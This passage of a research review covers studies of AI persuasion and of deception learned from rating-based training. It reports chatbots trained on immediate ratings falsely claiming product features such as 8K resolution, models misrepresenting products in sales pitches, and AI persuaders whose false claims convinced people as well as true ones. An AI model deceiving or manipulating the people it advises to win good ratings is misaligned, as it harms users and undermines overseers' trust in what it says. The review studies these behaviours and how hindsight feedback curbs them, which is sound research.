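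Deception and success didn't always increase together, and what a model learned from the reward varied with the task and the model. In sales, another model misrepresented products in 1.43% of pitches after training, up from 0.91%, but won hardly any more customers. On social media, one model gained engagement while spreading less disinformation.

The customers were simulated, but in a separate test real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56%.

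### How persuasive a proposer can be

Evidence on current models suggests that an approver may struggle to see through a slick pitch. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. AI systems and human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

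In another experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. An approver could similarly limit how much a proposer writes to her, but she would also lose some useful information.

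False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether listeners felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The listeners were members of the public, typically in a 14-minute chat. An approver with documents and staff might be better at spotting false claims.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later. This favors judging results afterwards, because an approver who chooses a plan on the day of the pitch feels the pitch's full effect, while one who rates the result ten months later may be mostly free of it. But a proposer that can talk to the approver again before she rates the result can start persuading her again.

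### Feedback after the result

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly compared judging advice before and after its results are known. They trained chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see a product's features for themselves. In one version, a simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the other, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out. A language model simulated both the customers and the outcomes.

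With immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied during training, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. A typical chatbot learned to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With ratings after the outcome, both satisfaction and real value rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to buy products that met certain requirements. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on its price, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0.

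| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart at the time. The difference appeared only once they knew what they had bought.

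This strongly supports Oesterheld's preference for rating one outcome, and nobody had to write down the value of every outcome in advance. The design also meets Della Penna's requirement fairly well, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so a false claim about the television couldn't improve it. A real adviser, though, might explain away a bad result. The study also doesn't show that hindsight feedback beats accurate forecasts, because neither chatbot was rewarded for forecasting.

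### Comparisons still to run

None of these studies trained one group of rival proposers with a share of the outcome for the winner only and another with a share for every proposer, then compared how much each group misled the approver. None of the language-model experiments compared rewarding models for results with rewarding them for accurate forecasts that a person then acted on. Hudson would like relative scoring tested in more complex settings, preferably with real data.

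El and Zou's sales task could be adapted for the first comparison. Two models would each pitch a product, and a customer would buy one and rate it after using it. The rating would set the reward, which would go only to the winning seller in one group and to both sellers in the other. Because the researchers know the true product descriptions, they could count the false claims in each group. They could then let the sellers write to the customer again before she rated the product, and measure how much this changed her rating.
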